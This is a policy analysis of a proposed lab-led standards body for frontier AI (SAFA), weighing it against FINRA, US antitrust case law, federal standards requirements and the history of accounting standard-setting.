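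Hassabis proposed that the standards body regularly update the benchmarks that make a model "Frontier-class", to keep pace with advancing capabilities, and that other models be exempt. If the threshold for testing rises with the best models, a developer could release a model next year that is as good at cyberattacks as one SAFA tested this year, and nobody would have to test it. Adding a fixed threshold for dangerous abilities would avoid this.

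### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It licenses people who sell securities, writes and enforces rules for their firms, watches for market manipulation and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). SAFA could formally adopt the same structure and functions, but FINRA's authority comes from an act of Congress.

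In 1938 Congress let associations of securities dealers register with the SEC and police their members. Today that association is FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes before they take effect, and it can add or delete rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Under the statute, the association's rules may not burden competition unnecessarily. Public governors outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, as the Council on Foreign Relations article on AI regulators points out.

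The SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. Kahn writes that it is the only federal agency with such authority, but Congress gave the FTC a similar role over horse racing. More importantly, the SEC's power covers only the securities business. The White House would like the SEC to supervise AI labs, but they aren't in that business, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to give SAFA a position like FINRA's.

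Even with its legal powers, FINRA has many critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply fully. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it restricted none, although SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG's clients may well benefit from criticism of FINRA, but the firm based its count on public records.

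### When supervision replaces antitrust law

Government supervision can also protect a private rule-maker from antitrust suits. The Supreme Court explained the limits of this protection in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that didn't belong to the Exchange but depended on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to cut the lines, and his business shrank. The Exchange gave Silver no warning or hearing and repeatedly refused to explain the order.

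The Exchange argued that federal securities law required it to regulate its members. The Court accepted that this duty could justify some restraints otherwise illegal under antitrust law, but only where immunity was necessary to make the securities law work, and "even then only to the minimum extent necessary". At the time, the SEC had no power to review the Exchange's treatment of a particular firm. Since nobody else could check for abuse, the Court applied antitrust law, and the Exchange lost because it couldn't justify cutting Silver off without a hearing. The Court added that the answer might be different if another form of review existed.

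*Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) was different. The Exchange's members charged fixed commissions, which would normally be plain price fixing. But the SEC could change the commissions and had been reviewing them for years. The Court unanimously found the Exchange immune from antitrust liability, because an antitrust court could otherwise have forbidden what the SEC was entitled to allow.

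In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring to make buyers of newly issued shares pay extra. The Court asked whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates, whether a regulator had authority over it, whether the regulator used that authority, and whether antitrust suits would create conflicting demands. Although the SEC disapproved of much of the alleged conduct, the Court ruled for the banks because juries might punish similar conduct that the SEC permitted.

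SAFA couldn't use this line of cases. No federal statute puts an agency in charge of AI evaluation standards, so a court would have no regulatory scheme to protect from conflict. If SAFA removed a small evaluator from its list without explanation, and the three labs then stopped giving it access to their models, the evaluator's position would be much like Silver's. Under the later *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* ruling, the lack of a hearing isn't a violation in itself, but courts can still treat a group more harshly if it controls something a competitor needs. Access to unreleased models could easily qualify.

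The White House's reported request that the labs agree first wouldn't give them antitrust immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices argued that federal officials knew about the programme. The Court held that tacit approval gives no immunity when Congress has specified how to obtain it and the companies haven't followed that procedure. For the same reason, an executive order endorsing SAFA might improve its standing with buyers but probably wouldn't protect it from an antitrust suit.

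This matters most for Hassabis's brief suggestion that his standards body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the danger became serious enough. If a statute let an agency approve and end the slowdown, the labs would have a good argument for immunity. If SAFA organised one by itself, that would be the kind of agreement with the greatest antitrust risk. Nobody has reported that SAFA plans to do this, but its charter would be safer if it ruled this out.

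However, supervision can leave competitors unable to bring antitrust claims. The investors in *Credit Suisse* lost theirs and had to rely on securities law and the SEC. If Congress put SAFA under an agency, a small developer shut out by SAFA's standards might likewise have to rely on that agency, which would offer little protection if officials approved whatever the labs proposed.

### The plan against eight requirements

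The table compares the reported plan with the requirements that ANSI, OMB and the courts apply to private standards, and with the lessons from paid testing. "Unknown" means nobody has published or reported enough to judge. The last column gives the kind of government reliance each gap would rule out until SAFA closes it.

| Requirement | Status | Evidence | Source | Reliance ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
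| Openness | Unknown | Membership rules are undecided | 李 | Federal use as a voluntary consensus standard |
| Balance | Unknown | The July proposal had outsiders on the board, but SAFA's voting rules are unreported | Hassabis | Federal use as a voluntary consensus standard |
| Freedom from dominance | Unmet so far | Three competing labs are leading the design | The Information | A presumption that labs following the standard obey the law |
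| Appeals | Unknown | No report describes enforcement or appeals | Stan | Any rule under which failing the test stops a sale |
| Independent funding | Unknown | The July proposal expected most money to come from industry | Hassabis | A safe harbour based on SAFA's own certificates |
| Writing separate from testing | Unknown | The working group is still debating whether SAFA should test | 金融界 | A safe harbour based on SAFA's own test results |
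| Conflict controls | Unknown | No policy reported, and one possible adviser sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board | 李 | Official use of SAFA's interpretations or its list of auditors |
| Government review | Unmet | The labs plan to launch without government oversight | The Information | A binding rule that takes effect when SAFA adopts it |

The law directly supports some entries in the last column. Without openness, balance and appeals, a SAFA standard wouldn't be a voluntary consensus standard under Circular A-119, and SAFA would struggle to claim the 2004 Act's protection from treble damages. A law that made SAFA's decisions immediately binding would raise the *Carter Coal* problem of competitors making rules for each other.

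The entries on dominance, funding, testing and conflicts are judgments about what would be sensible. A state could lawfully give a safe harbour to any lab with a SAFA certificate, however SAFA was funded. The state would then take away injured people's claims because an organisation that the labs designed, and might also fund, had certified the lab.

Courts and governments could still rely on SAFA's test in several ways. A court could treat it as evidence of what careful labs do. A federal agency could study a version fixed by date, decide that the token budget and pass mark make sense, and adopt it. California wouldn't need to adopt anything, because SB 53 already holds labs to their published frameworks. If SAFA's founders wrote the test into their frameworks, it could become legally binding on them within weeks, even if it met none of the eight requirements.

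### Acting before Congress does

Supporters of an industry body argue mainly that the need is urgent. Hassabis says that AI is advancing faster than the field's understanding of it and that companies are in an intense race. If three leading labs can agree on a cyber test in a few months, someone may catch a dangerous model before a regulator exists.

The July proposal attracted support from people who usually disagree. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who has generally opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government control. But they were responding to a proposal for a body with federal oversight, so their comments don't show support for SAFA as the later reports describe it. Critics were also responding to the July proposal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer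 of deep learning, understood the case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the tests mandatory. The reports on SAFA mention auditors but no plan for mandatory tests.

Other critics worry about competition. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but asks "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with all three labs, so he has a commercial reason to object, but anyone running an open process would have to hear from competitors like him.

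How much SAFA would disadvantage rivals depends partly on buyers. Developers outside the first round wouldn't have to pay for its tests, so direct costs are unlikely to be a problem at first. But Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry significant prestige. If hospitals and government departments began asking for SAFA-reviewed models, a developer that SAFA had no plans to review could lose sales without failing a test. Letting any developer request a review on the same terms would largely solve this.

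A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already publishes guidance on testing, and the three companies behind SAFA are among its founders. SAFA would need to do something the Forum doesn't, such as set pass marks or publish the names of labs that miss them.

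SAFA could also be less open than the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December on a framework for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It will consult its members about the comments and decide which to use. ANSI's rules require much more, but SAFA hasn't publicly promised even this much.

### Neutral money for the rules

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, written in July before the SAFA reports, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose dividing the work differently, into three functions with separate finances. Neutral groups would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", using no money from AI companies. The labs would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, with national security expertise from an organisation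 like RAND and civil rights expertise from one like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

The labs would also sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The article also proposes certifying a lab's continuing process for monitoring its models instead of a score from a single day, because models change quickly.

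SAFA would give industry the job that Nguyen and colleagues don't want it to have, and the drug-trial evidence supports their concern. But their funding rule may be too strict, since it might forbid a compulsory levy on the labs even if a public body controlled the levy.

### The accounting model

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more worried about the White House in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June, the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire a member of the FTC despite a law limiting such removals. Lawfare concludes that this rules out an AI agency whose commissioners the president can't remove at will. Gadinis wants a private but independent board to write the standard and outside auditors to check that each lab follows it.

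The design of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI comes from accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession's organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for a quarter of a century it was "a club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its full-time members left their firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments, but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

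SAFA resembles the 1973 committee more than the 2001 board. It would write standards and set qualifications for auditors, as Gadinis wants, but the industry would choose the people in charge. In his history, the accountants gave up control because a government agency withheld something they wanted. An American agency could put similar pressure on SAFA by refusing to recognise its tests until the labs no longer paid its decision-makers, though that agency would still answer to the president.

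The accounting model is weaker on auditors, because companies choose and pay their own. After Enron's collapse, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The same law gave the American accounting standards board a mandatory fee from listed companies, so it no longer had to rely on voluntary contributions. Gadinis's plan for AI would probably need a similar inspection board and mandatory fee, both of which would require Congress.
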